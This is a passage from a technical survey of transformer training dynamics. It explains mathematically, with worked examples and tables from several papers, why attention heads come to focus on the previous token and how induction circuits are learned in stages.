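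The ablation most relevant to lag 1 changes which blocks are most important. When Yüksel and colleagues made the farthest block (lags 12 and 13, or the tokens 13 and 14 places before the target) the most important, the heads learned it first. Staged learning was generally easier to see with this reversed order than when the nearest block was most important, so the architecture did not strongly favor nearby positions. The overall pattern also held when they replaced the AdamW optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent or drew new sequences at every step.

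### How long attention stays uniform

The initial wait can be long because the value-output weights have to learn from a mixture of many tokens, only one of which is useful. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) calculate how long this wait lasts when a single position is informative. In their task, a sequence contains $T$ random tokens of dimension $d$, and the target is the last token multiplied by a fixed matrix $W^\star$. As in the regression task above, the model has one free score per position and one matrix $W$.

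Starting from $W = 0$ and uniform attention, the whole of training reduces to two numbers. One is $w$, the extent to which $W$ has grown in the direction of $W^\star$, and the other is $\Delta$, the score gap between the useful position and the rest. If $s$ is the attention on the useful position, then

$$\dot w = \frac{s(\sqrt d - s w)}{d} - \frac{(1-s)^2 w}{d(T-1)}$$

$$\dot \Delta = s(1-s) \left( \frac{w(\sqrt d - s w)}{d} + \frac{(1-s) w^2}{d(T-1)} \right)$$

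In each equation the first term comes from the useful token and the second from noise contributed by the others. At the start $w = 0$ and $s = 1/T$, so $\dot\Delta = 0$ and $\dot w = 1/(T\sqrt d)$. Writing $\lambda$ for this initial rate and keeping only the leading terms near the start, Zucchet and colleagues obtain

$$w \approx \sinh(\lambda t), \qquad \Delta \approx \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$$

At first $w$ grows like $\lambda t$ and $\Delta$ like $(\lambda t)^2/2$, the same lag between value-output weights and attention as before. Later both grow exponentially at the same rate, because each feeds the other. The time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

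$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2} \ln\!\left( 2 \varepsilon T \sqrt d \right)$$

Here time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $d = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, doubling the sequence from 256 to 512 tokens makes the wait about 2.2 times as long. The loss stays almost flat during the wait and then drops sharply, even though the data and the learning rate don't change.

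After the drop, attention changes more slowly than $W$. While the useful position receives less than all of the attention, $W$ overshoots its target to compensate, and it shrinks back as $\Delta$ keeps growing.

Repetition shortens the wait before attention concentrates. If the useful token appears $B$ times in the sequence, uniform attention gives it $B$ times the weight, and the wait falls to about $1/B$ of its length. The predicted wait is proportional to $T B^{-1} d^{0.5}$, and simulations gave fitted exponents of 0.99, −0.99 and 0.49.

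The other kind of repetition is across examples, where one particular token occupies the useful position with probability $p$. The wait is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.25$, this cuts it by about half. The model quickly learns what to write for the frequent token, which is enough to shift attention to the right position. It then learns the remaining tokens faster because attention is already there. The advantage is temporary, since the model takes longer in the end to learn to handle the other tokens well.

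In a causal language model, attention may concentrate on the preceding token sooner than the formula suggests, because the formula is calculated for a single fixed length. Position $t$ has only $t$ candidates, so at the fourth position uniform attention already puts a quarter of the weight on the preceding token. If one set of key-query weights can produce a lag of 1 at every position, what is learned at early positions carries over to late ones.

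The trends held in more realistic models, though the exponents changed. In a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, where the useful positions varied and carried a marker, the wait scaled as $d^{1.29} T^{0.80} B^{-0.80}$. These runs used the Adam optimizer, and plain stochastic gradient descent was much slower.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences of key-value pairs followed by a repeated key, for which the model had to output the matching value. Transformers usually solve this task with an induction circuit. The wait before the model learned the task grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, whereas in the single-layer theory it grows with sequence length to a power of about 1. The researchers suggest that the exponent is larger because two attention patterns have to form jointly, and they found that the patterns in the two layers did form at the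 same time.

On this task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. Too much repetition worsened results on test sequences without repetition. For instance, when a key appears several times, the model can succeed by choosing the most frequent value, but this strategy fails when each key appears only once.

### Softmax sharpens attention even when the task does not require it

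In the tasks so far, a head has to concentrate its attention because the information it needs is at particular positions, but this explains only part of the tendency to concentrate. Varre and colleagues study a model in which every position could be equally useful. The model has a score vector $z$, attention $s = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$ and one trainable column $v_j$ per position. The loss depends only on how well $\sum_j s_j v_j$ agrees with a fixed vector $\beta$, so uniform attention would also be a good solution.

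With a logistic loss, the counterpart of cross-entropy for two classes, let $u_j = \beta \cdot v_j$ be the amount that position $j$ contributes in the right direction. Gradient flow gives

$$\dot u_j = \gamma \lVert \beta \rVert^2 s_j, \qquad \dot z_j = \gamma\, s_j \Big( u_j - \sum_i s_i u_i \Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. A position with more attention improves its column faster, and a better column attracts more attention. Varre and colleagues prove that the ranking of the positions never changes and that in the limit the leader takes all of the attention. Which position leads depends entirely on initialization, so this effect can explain why attention becomes narrow but gives no reason for it to settle at lag 1.

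The strength of the effect depends on how long the gradient lasts. Under logistic loss, the total of $\gamma$ over time grows without limit but only logarithmically, so full concentration takes a very long time. Under squared loss, the total is finite and attention sharpens only partway. Yüksel and colleagues do prove complete concentration under squared loss, but in their task the other positions add only noise or a different signal. Varre and colleagues find that attention sharpens less when the target is a probability distribution, as in text where several next tokens are possible, than in classification.

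The polarizing effect depends on subtracting the average. It disappears if a sigmoid replaces softmax and each position's weight no longer depends on the others. Consistent with this, a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter language models, matched in settings and compute, found that the softmax model put a much larger share of attention on single tokens than the sigmoid model did.

Concentrating attention on one token can make a classifier easy to disrupt. Varre and colleagues divided a vocabulary into disjoint sets and built each input from one set, so that any one token revealed the class. Changing one token often made a transformer with a single softmax head misclassify the input. This weakness gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

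Sharpening can also favor other attention patterns. If the first token has the leading column at every position, the same equations produce an attention sink on that token.

### Attention can also spread out again

In the models above, once one position has established its lead, attention never becomes more evenly spread again. It can when token embeddings are also trainable. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze a one-layer, one-head transformer whose embeddings, attention weights and output weights all start small. The model has no position vectors, so attention can depend only on which tokens are present.

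The data come from a Markov chain that repeats the current token with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws from a fixed distribution in which one token is much more common than the rest. Since the next token depends only on the current one and the model has no skip connection, the head should attend to the current token, but early in training it attends elsewhere.

At first the embeddings and output weights grow along a single direction set by the token frequencies. The attention weights hardly move because their gradient is zero at the origin, as derived above. Soon the model predicts each token according to its overall frequency, regardless of context. The attention weights then grow exponentially, and every query attends more and more to the common token.

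This focus then causes its own decline, because attention scores depend on the embeddings. As attention grows, it pushes the common token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings in opposite directions. The rare tokens' embeddings shrink, which reduces the score differences that had favored the common token, and attention spreads out again. Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens eventually give the embeddings a new direction to grow in, and another cycle begins.

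On synthetic data with token frequencies of 75, 19, 5 and 1 percent, attention to the most common token rose for every query between steps 350 and 550, then fell for queries from the other tokens. Chen and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they trained the same simplified model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention from the word "continue" shifted toward whitespace, the most common token, then spread out and settled on "continue" itself. Runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, gave comparable results.

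These results show that the first token to receive much attention need not be the most useful one for the task. If attention can select tokens by content, their frequency can determine which ones receive the most attention early in training. The growth of a previous-token head therefore depends partly on how easily a model can use position rather than content. The results do not measure attention by distance, however, and the model behind them could not have formed a previous-token head.

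### When the strongest position is the previous token

In theory, a head that selects by position concentrates its attention on lag 1 only if nearby tokens are the most predictive. In the regression task, the previous token must have the largest signal strength, because nothing else in the equations favors it. Yüksel and colleagues put the nearest block first because nearby tokens in natural language are more strongly correlated, but they offer this as motivation and do not measure it. Information measures on Markov chains give one way to state the condition more precisely.

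The current token is often even more informative. But if a skip connection already carries it to the output, the model can learn its contribution without attention. This removes that contribution from the remainder $G - P$, which reduces the benefit of attending to the current token. The benefit of a previous-token head then depends on how much the token at $t-1$ adds to a prediction that already uses the token at $t$.

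Correlations between positions make the ranking even less clear. The theorems assume there are none, but in text the token at $t-2$ partly predicts the token at $t-1$, so a head can gain some of the same information from either. Yüksel and colleagues note that without this assumption, a ranking that accounts for the correlations would have to replace the simple order of signal strengths.

The account fits the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, where previous-token attention began to rise while common sequences of three and four tokens were becoming easier to predict. It does not cover a head that is useful only as input to an induction head. The gradient formula still holds in a deeper model, but the benefit $b_j$ then includes the effect of $v_j$ on later layers. If no later head uses the first-layer head's output, and the copied token does not directly help the prediction,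 the benefit is zero at every position, even if the value-output weights are large.

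## Theory with one attention layer: how the attention pattern decides which output logits grow

The gradient on an attention score depends on what the value-output weights have already learned, and those weights learn only from the tokens that the head attends to. Holding the attention pattern fixed isolates the effect of attention on what the value-output weights learn.

### The gradient when attention stays fixed

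Suppose a head gives attention $a_i$ to position $i$, which holds token $x_i$. The embedding, the value-output weights and the unembedding together act as a table $M$, whose entry $M_{kj}$ is what the head adds to the logit of token $k$ when it attends only to token $j$. When the head attends to several positions, it adds $\sum_i a_i M_{k,x_i}$ to the logit of token $k$.

Let $y$ be the actual next token and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives to token $k$. For one prediction, gradient descent moves the entry in the direction

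$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_{kj}} = \big(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k\big) \sum_{i:\,x_i=j} a_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if the next token is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the total attention on copies of token $j$. If attention depends only on position, averaging over the training data gives

$$\dot M_{kj} = \sum_i a_i\, P(x_i=j)\, \Big( P(y=k \mid x_i=j) - \mathbb{E}[\,p_k \mid x_i=j\,] \Big)$$

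The logit of $k$ given $j$ therefore grows faster when the head attends more to the positions where $j$ appears, when $j$ appears there often, and when $k$ follows more often than the model predicts. Once the prediction is right, the bracket is zero and growth stops, however much attention $j$ receives. Training a real model updates the factors of $M$ separately, which changes the growth rates, but the error is still multiplied by the attention.

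The gradient on a token's embedding also depends on the attention pattern. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) splits this gradient into parts that arrive through the values, the keys and the queries. The value part multiplies the probability of each next token, given that the embedded token is present, by the average attention the embedded token receives in those cases. A token the head ignores therefore gets little training signal through the values.

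### An example with eight earlier positions

In this example, a head can attend to the eight positions before the current one (lags 1 to 8). Token A occupies each of these positions in 1 percent of sequences. When A is one step back, token B is 20 percentage points more likely than the model currently predicts. When A is four steps back, the same is true of token D. A has no other effect on either token.

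| | Uniform attention | 0.9 on lag 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on lag 1 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 7.2 times more |
| Attention on each other lag | 0.125 | 0.0143 | 8.75 times less |
| Initial growth rate of $M_{BA}$ | 0.00025 | 0.0018 | 7.2 times faster |
| Initial growth rate of $M_{DA}$ | 0.00025 | 0.0000286 | 8.75 times slower |

The two associations are equally strong in the data, and under uniform attention the head learns them equally fast. After attention moves to lag 1, the entry for B grows 63 times faster than the entry for D.

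The difference in the logits is even larger, because attention sets how fast the entry grows and then multiplies the entry again when the head writes to the output. Compared with uniform attention, B's logit initially grows about 52 times faster when A is one step back, and D's logit grows about 77 times more slowly when A is four steps back.

In the coupled equations of Yüksel and colleagues, feedback favors whatever the head learned first. Once attention has moved to lag 1 because B follows A at that lag, the head also learns other lag-1 associations faster, even those that don't involve A or B. As the model's predictions from lag 1 improve, the prediction error shrinks and the feedback weakens.

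### Slow associations and conflicting ones

A softmax always leaves some attention on the other positions, so an association at lag 4 still produces a gradient as long as the model makes errors that learning the association could correct. The effect of this gradient depends on where else A occurs. If A rarely appeared at lag 1, the head could learn the association with D through longer training. If A made D more likely at all eight distances, moving attention to lag 1 would not hinder learning, because the attention weights sum to one and every position provides evidence for the same association.

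The example above is harder because $M$ has only one entry for D given A, whatever the distance between them. Raising this entry to improve predictions when A is at lag 4 also makes the head wrongly promote D when A is at lag 1, where attention is 63 times stronger. The entry stops growing once the model overpredicts D by about 0.3 percentage points when A is at lag 1, but the model still underpredicts D by almost 20 points when A is at lag 4. With uniform attention, the head would raise D by about 2.5 points wherever A appeared, so the conflict would remain.

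Further training with the same attention pattern cannot fix this, but a second head that attends to lag 4 or a later change in the first head's attention can. An early preference for lag 1 therefore delays the learning of associations at other distances and can block it within one head, but the model can still learn them.

### Output weights first, attention second

At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, and the value-output weights have to learn something before it can shift. This reverses the order described so far, in which the attention pattern came first. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* that, on one simple task, the order in which attention and the value-output weights learn affects whether the model learns at all.

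The task is to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol $s$, which the model has to discover from labeled examples. The alphabet has $d$ symbols, strings have random lengths without an upper limit, and half of them contain $s$. The model has one head without position vectors. It learns an attention score $\alpha_i$ and an output weight $\beta_i$ for each symbol, and computes

$$\hat y = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

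where $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on copies of symbol $i$. The correct answer is 1 if the string contains $s$ and −1 otherwise. A nearly perfect solution has $\beta_s = 2$, all other output weights at zero, and almost all attention on $s$ whenever it is present.

For squared loss, the two gradients on a single string are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i} = (\hat y - y)\,\gamma_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_i} = (\hat y - y)\,\gamma_i \Big( \beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j \Big)$$

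The first is again the error times the attention. The second has the same form as the score gradient derived earlier and is zero whenever all output weights are equal.

Han and Ghoshdastidar train the model in three phases, starting with every $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ at zero:

1. They take one gradient step on the output weights. The model initially answers −1 for every string, so only strings that contain $s$ produce an error. In those strings, $s$ receives an average attention of $2/d$, and each other symbol receives about half as much. With 50 symbols and a step size of $\eta_1$, the output weight of $s$ becomes $0.04\,\eta_1$, and the others become about $0.0196\,\eta_1$.
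2. They take one large step on the attention scores. Since $\beta_s$ is now above average, this step moves nearly all attention to $s$ in the strings that contain it.
3. They freeze attention and train the output weights until $\beta_s$ approaches 2.

By the theorem, this procedure brings the loss below any chosen level for every possible target symbol. Three simpler procedures fail: training only the attention scores, training only the output weights, and taking one attention step before training the output weights. Each leaves the loss above a fixed constant for at least one target symbol. Attention-first training fails because the initial output weights are set before the model has learned anything about the target, so they can send attention to the wrong symbol.

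Ordinary training, which updates everything at once, follows a similar course. In an experiment with 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. The gap between attention to the target and attention to any other symbol reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar then compared training schedules on six tasks. The table gives the test accuracy for three of those tasks, averaged over 50 runs.

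| Training schedule | Contains $s$ | In-context bigrams | Contains both of two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The in-context bigram task is the closest to an induction circuit, but in that experiment the first layer is fixed to attend to the preceding token. The result therefore concerns the later head that uses this information and does not show when the previous-token head would form.

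The last column is an exception. Its task needs several heads, so the model had four, with random initial output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads may by chance favor one of the target symbols initially, which would give their attention a useful gradient from the start. They expect the order of training to matter most in narrow, shallow models. So a language model with many randomly initialized heads may depend less on learning its outputs first than the theorem suggests.

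### The same order in models trained on text

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar order for models whose weights are all trained together on natural text. The transformer it studies consists of attention layers with skip connections, and each layer has a trainable score for every distance between positions. All weights start close to zero. The paper approximates each set of weights by its leading term, the part of its growth that dominates early in training.

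Let $\tau$ be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. After many small steps, the leading terms are approximately

$$W_{\text{out}} \approx \tau \bar B, \qquad W_{\text{value}} \approx \frac{\tau^2}{2}\, \bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top, \qquad W_{\text{attention}} \approx \frac{\tau^4}{8}\, \bar Q$$

Here $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the residual stream into logits, and $\bar B$, $\bar\Phi$ and $\bar Q$ are statistics of the training text. The distance scores grow at the same rate as $W_{\text{attention}}$, but with a different statistic.

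The powers of $\tau$ follow from the chain rule. The output weights can start learning immediately from the current token, which reaches them through the skip connection, so they grow like $\tau$. The gradient on the value weights contains the output weights as a factor, so it also grows like $\tau$, and the value weights grow like $\tau^2/2$. The gradient on attention contains both the output and value weights as factors, so it grows like $\tau^3/2$, and the attention weights grow like $\tau^4/8$. At $\tau = 0.025$, the coefficients are 0.025 for the output weights, about 0.0003 for the value weights and about 0.00000005 for the attention weights.

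Im and colleagues build the statistics from three basis functions:

- The bigram mapping $\bar B$ records how often one token directly follows another. Its entry for token $i$ followed by token $j$ is $P(i)P(j \mid i) - P(i)/|\mathcal V|$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. This equals the growth rate derived above for a head that attends only to the current token, when the model's initial guess is uniform.
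- The interchangeability mapping $\bar B^\top \bar B$ gives high scores to pairs of tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "they" and "she".
- The context mapping $\bar\Phi$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, such as "pond" before "fish". It weights all earlier positions equally because attention is still uniform at this stage.

The attention statistic $\bar Q$ combines these functions. A token attracts attention if the associations learned so far make it useful for predicting the next token. Likewise, a distance's score rises if the tokens at that distance are better predictors than average. Lag 1 can score highest, but the theory does not guarantee it, because associations like the one between "pond" and "fish" hold at many distances and need not favor the previous token. The leading terms are also identical in every layer, so they can't explain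 why previous-token heads and induction heads end up in different layers.

To check the theory, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. They compared the learned and predicted weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for all 100 passes through the data. With a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

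These measurements matter because the informal version of the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for attention. At $\tau = 0.025$ and a length of 200, its error bound on the attention weights is far larger than their leading coefficient. The experiment confirms which associations the weights contain, but it does not test the predicted growth rates, because cosine similarity ignores size.

Im and colleagues also compared the token associations in Pythia-1.4B with the predictions for web text. Early in training, the two agreed closely in every layer, except for the first layer's attention weights. The associations later diverged from the predictions, starting in the earlier layers. This comparison covers attention based on token content, so it provides no evidence about attention to the previous position.

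### Associations that need more than one token

Learning the outputs first works only if tokens are informative on their own. Yao and colleagues study the case where they are not, in models whose embeddings start very small. They find that an embedding first reflects which answers tend to occur with its token, and only later how those answers depend on the other tokens present.

The delay arises because each additional token in an association multiplies the gradient by another embedding. If embeddings have a typical size of 0.01, the signal from a pair of tokens starts roughly 100 times weaker than the signal from a single token. This difference disappears as the embeddings grow.

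Two arithmetic tasks illustrate the difference. In ordinary addition, either number alone makes some sums more likely, and the embeddings soon arranged the numbers in order. In modular addition, where the answer wraps around after a maximum, one number alone leaves every answer equally likely. The embeddings of all the numbers pointed in almost the same direction, and the model made little progress until the signal from pairs of numbers became strong enough.

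Yao and colleagues ran these experiments on feed-forward networks, but the gradient in an attention layer suggests that a previous-token head faces a similar problem. If the token at $t-1$ is informative only in combination with the token at $t$, the value-output weights can learn little from it alone, and the gradient does little to increase attention to it.

### When attention shuts out earlier content

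Once the model has learned the outputs, its attention can shift in a way that makes earlier tokens unavailable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) reports this in a model trained on sequences of the form $x\ y\ x'\ y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital city of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes, such as "Paris". Both attributes are correct in a fraction $\rho$ of sequences and random in the rest, so the first pair is a clue to whether the second attribute will be correct.

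Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the attention gradient at $x'$, where the model predicts $y'$, for sequences with correct attributes. They assume that the value weights have already learned to raise the logit of each subject's correct attribute by $\beta$ and that attention is still uniform. With position vectors $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and their mean $\bar p$, the key-query weights move in the direction

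$$-\nabla L = \frac13 \sum_{t=1}^{3} w_t\, (p_t - \bar p)\, p_3^\top$$

Each $w_t$ measures how much the token at position $t$ would improve the prediction. Since the head attends equally to $x$ and $x'$, the model gives about half the probability to each subject's attribute. The first subject promotes the wrong answer, so $w_1 \approx -\beta/2$. The first attribute has almost no effect, so $w_2 \approx 0$, and the second subject promotes the right answer, so $w_3 \approx \beta/2$.

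A step of size $\eta$ puts the score of $x'$ above that of $y$ by $\eta\beta/6$ and above that of $x$ by $\eta\beta/3$. With $\eta\beta = 18$, these gaps are 3 and 6, and $x'$ receives about 95 percent of the attention. The calculation applies while $y$ still has little influence on the logits. When the model's attention is fixed and uniform, training later makes $y$ cancel the wrong answer that $x$ promotes, which would weaken the push toward $x'$.

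The head favors the latest token, $x'$ (lag 0), over the token before it, $y$ (lag 1). The model stores its facts in the value weights, so the head must attend to $x'$ to retrieve the matching attribute, and this gradient does not increase attention to $y$. Positional attention therefore cuts off other content in this case, but the head is not a previous-token head.

The effect on later learning was clearest when every training sequence was correct ($\rho = 1$). When attention was fixed to be uniform, the model developed an internal distinction between true and false sequences, although it had never seen a false one. When the key-query weights could train, attention quickly settled on the current token, information about $x$ and $y$ no longer reached the prediction, and the distinction did not develop.

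A small share of false sequences was enough to change this. At $\rho = 0.99$, a model with trainable attention memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches and began to separate true from false sequences after about 7,500. At $\rho = 0.999$, the separation still emerged, but later. Ravfogel and colleagues say that their attention gradient does not explain why. The value-output gradient suggests one possible reason, which is that false sequences keep producing errors that the earlier tokens could help correct, whereas at $\rho = 1$ the model can ignore those tokens without predicting any worse.

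## Theory with trigger tokens: the previous-token head as the last part to be learned

When a previous-token head serves only as input to an induction head, its attention gets no training signal until the induction head starts to use what it copies. Bietti and colleagues built a task in which this is the previous-token head's only use. In their analysis, the model learns the circuit backwards from the output. It first learns what the induction head should output, then what that head should attend to, and only then where the first layer should attend.

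### Characters with a different successor in every sequence

The sequences come from the trigger task described earlier, with a vocabulary of 65 characters. Let $\pi(j \mid i)$ be the frequency with which character $j$ follows character $i$ in the Shakespeare text, and let $o_q$ be the output character that always follows trigger $q$ within one sequence. Then

$$P(z_{t+1}=j \mid z_t=i) = \begin{cases} \pi(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger} \\ 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is a trigger and } j=o_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

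If "a" is a trigger, "k" might follow every "a" in one sequence and "m" might follow every "a" in the next. The triggers can stay the same across sequences or change at random. A model cannot infer a trigger's output the first time the trigger appears in a sequence, so accuracy counts only predictions from the second appearance onward.

The accuracies reported earlier, at least 95 percent with two layers and about 55 percent with one, come from ordinary transformers with one head per layer, on a task with three triggers. Bietti and colleagues suggest that one attention layer has trouble with an interaction between three tokens, here the earlier trigger, its output and the later trigger. In the two-layer model, the first-layer head always attended to the previous token.

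### Weight matrices as associative memories

To follow what each part of the model learns, Bietti and colleagues treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of input-output pairs. If $x_i$ is an input vector and $y_j$ an output vector, the matrix

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, y_j x_i^\top$$

stores the pair $(i,j)$ with strength $\alpha_{ij}$. When all the vectors have unit length and are nearly perpendicular, $y_j^\top W x_i$ is close to $\alpha_{ij}$, so multiplying by $W$ retrieves what the matrix has stored for input $i$.

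In the 128 dimensions used in most of the experiments, two random vectors typically overlap by about 0.09. A matrix that links each of 65 characters to one partner with strength 1 therefore gives a wrong partner a score of around 0.14, positive or negative, which is well below the right partner's score.

Gradient descent produces matrices of this form. For a matrix that maps token embeddings to logits, each update is a sum of such pairs, weighted by the prediction error, as in the fixed-attention gradient derived earlier. If the input is a sum of several vectors and only some of them help predict the answer, the update depends on the average input for each answer, so anything unrelated to the answer cancels out, given enough data.

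The simplified model keeps only what it needs for this analysis. Token embeddings, position vectors and output vectors stay at random values throughout training. So do the value-output weights of the first layer and the value matrix of the second. The query matrices are fixed to the identity, so one matrix per layer determines attention. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, $u_a$ the output vector that raises its logit, and $p_t$ the vector for position $t$. Let $R = W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}$ be the first layer's fixed remapping and $V = W_V^{(2)}$ the second layer's value matrix, with layer numbers in parentheses. Three memories then produce an induction circuit:

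$$W_K^{(1)} = \sum_{t \ge 2} p_{t-1}\,p_t^\top, \qquad W_K^{(2)} = \sum_{a} (R e_a)\, e_a^\top, \qquad W_O^{(2)} = \sum_a u_a (V e_a)^\top$$

An attention score is the key input times $W_K$ times the query input. The first matrix links each position to the one before it. The second matrix is a sum over possible triggers and links each one to its remapped copy, which a previous-token head would have placed one position later. The third matrix links each attended token to its own logit. A linear feed-forward layer $W_F$ can store the ordinary character frequencies separately.

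### The output matrix learns from an average of the whole sequence

Bietti and colleagues prove their theorem for an even simpler case. Each sequence has one trigger, which appears exactly twice, the second time at the last position $T$. All characters are equally likely apart from the forced output. The loss covers only the prediction after the second trigger. The model has no feed-forward layer. The three matrices start at zero, and each takes one gradient step, calculated for unlimited data, in the order $W_O^{(2)}$, $W_K^{(2)}$, $W_K^{(1)}$.

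With both key matrices at zero, the second-layer head reads an average of the whole sequence. Let $x$ be this average after multiplication by $V$, $y$ the correct answer, $N$ the number of characters and $\eta$ the step size. The first step gives

$$W_O^{(2)} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k \big( \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=k] - \mathbb{E}[x] \big)^\top$$

The answer also appears once earlier in the sequence, directly after the first trigger. If the answer is $k$, that position certainly contains $k$, while the other positions are no more likely to contain it than usual. The difference in brackets is therefore mainly $V e_k / T$, and the matrix learns to link each character to its own logit:

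$$u_k^\top W_O^{(2)} V e_j \approx \frac{\eta}{NT}\,\mathbf{1}[j=k]$$

In the same step, $W_O^{(2)}$ also learns a spurious link from a remapped copy of the answer to the answer's logit. The copy is present because uniform attention in the first layer mixes it into the answer's own position and every later one. If the answer first appears around the middle of the sequence, this link is about 70 percent as strong as the intended one. Bietti and colleagues expect the link to fade once attention focuses on the right tokens.

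Predictions are still close to random after this step, although the matrix is correct for every character. The head now raises the logit of every character in the sequence, without distinguishing the answer from the others.

### The second layer learns what to look for

The sequence C D E A B F G A, where A is the trigger and B its output, illustrates the second step. Under uniform attention, the first layer gives each position an average of all tokens up to that point. The table shows A's share of this average, and what its share would be if the layer already had a previous-token head.

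| Position | Token | Share of A under uniform attention | Share of A with a previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | D | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | E | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 0.20 | 1 |
| 6 | F | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | G | 0.14 | 0 |
| 8 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

Because $W_O^{(2)}$ links every token to its own logit, the second-layer head can raise the correct logit only by attending to position 5. The gradient on $W_K^{(2)}$ therefore links the query, A, to whatever has a larger share in the key at position 5 than in the average key. This includes A itself, whose share is 0.20 at position 5 and about 0.13 on average.

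The output token B also stands out at position 5, but it changes from sequence to sequence, so links from A to particular outputs largely cancel. The link from A to its own remapped copy recurs whenever A is the trigger, so $W_K^{(2)}$ learns to match the trigger before any previous-token head exists, using the weak trigger signal that uniform attention adds to the keys.

The model still can't answer correctly. Every position from the first A onward contains some of A, and positions 4 and 8, where the token is A, contain the most. The second layer attends slightly more to those two positions, so the model tends to predict A, the trigger itself.

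### Only then does the first layer favor position t−1

Suppose the first layer moves a little attention at position $t$ toward an earlier position $s$. The key at $t$ then contains more of the token $z_s$. If $z_s$ is the trigger, the second layer attends more to position $t$ and raises the logit of the token there. This improves the prediction only if the token at $t$ is the right answer. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the link from tokens to logits and $\alpha'$ the strength of the trigger match. The benefit of moving attention from $t$ to $s$ is then proportional to

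$$\alpha\,\alpha'\;\mathbf{1}[z_t = y]\;\mathbf{1}[z_s = q]$$

In the example, only $s=4$ and $t=5$ satisfy both conditions. In another sequence the pair might be 20 and 21, but the answer's earlier copy always comes directly after the trigger, so the useful lag is 1 in every sequence. At any other lag, the token at $t$ could equal the answer only by chance.

Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the first trigger stands at position $t-1$. Averaged over sequences, and with the second layer's softmax replaced by its linear approximation near zero, the step gives

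$$p_s^\top W_K^{(1)} p_t \approx \frac{c}{t} \Big[ \rho_t \Big( \mathbf{1}[s=t-1] - \frac1t \Big) + O(1/N) \Big]$$

for every $s \le t$, where $c = \eta\alpha\alpha'(T-1)/T^2$ is the same at every position. At position 5, apart from the common factor, the preceding position gains 0.8 and each of the other four loses 0.2. A large enough step size turns this difference into sharp attention.

The argument favors lag 1 only because each output in the data comes right after its trigger. If each output came two places after its trigger, the same argument would favor lag 2. The strength of a link also includes a factor of $1/t$, because uniform attention spreads over more tokens later in the sequence. This factor makes a link ten times weaker at position 100 than at position 10, even if the first trigger is equally likely to come just before either position.

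First-layer attention is learned last because its gradient depends on the product $\alpha\alpha'$. The gradient is zero if the model has not learned to turn attended tokens into logits or if the second layer does not yet respond to the trigger.

### Freezing the matrices one at a time

Bietti and colleagues then trained the simplified model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on sequences of 256 characters with five random triggers. To isolate the circuit, they removed the feed-forward layer and computed the loss only after repeated triggers. In different runs, they froze some of the matrices at their initial values until iteration 300.

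They measured each matrix by its recall, the share of desired pairs for which the right partner gets the highest score. For $W_K^{(1)}$, this is the share of positions for which the preceding position gets the highest score.

| What could train first | Result |
|---|---|
| Key matrices, with $W_O^{(2)}$ frozen | No learning |
| $W_O^{(2)}$, with the key matrices frozen | Correct output links, but poor accuracy |
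| $W_O^{(2)}$ and $W_K^{(2)}$, with $W_K^{(1)}$ frozen | The second layer learned to match triggers |
| $W_O^{(2)}$ and $W_K^{(1)}$, with $W_K^{(2)}$ frozen | The first layer had more difficulty learning |

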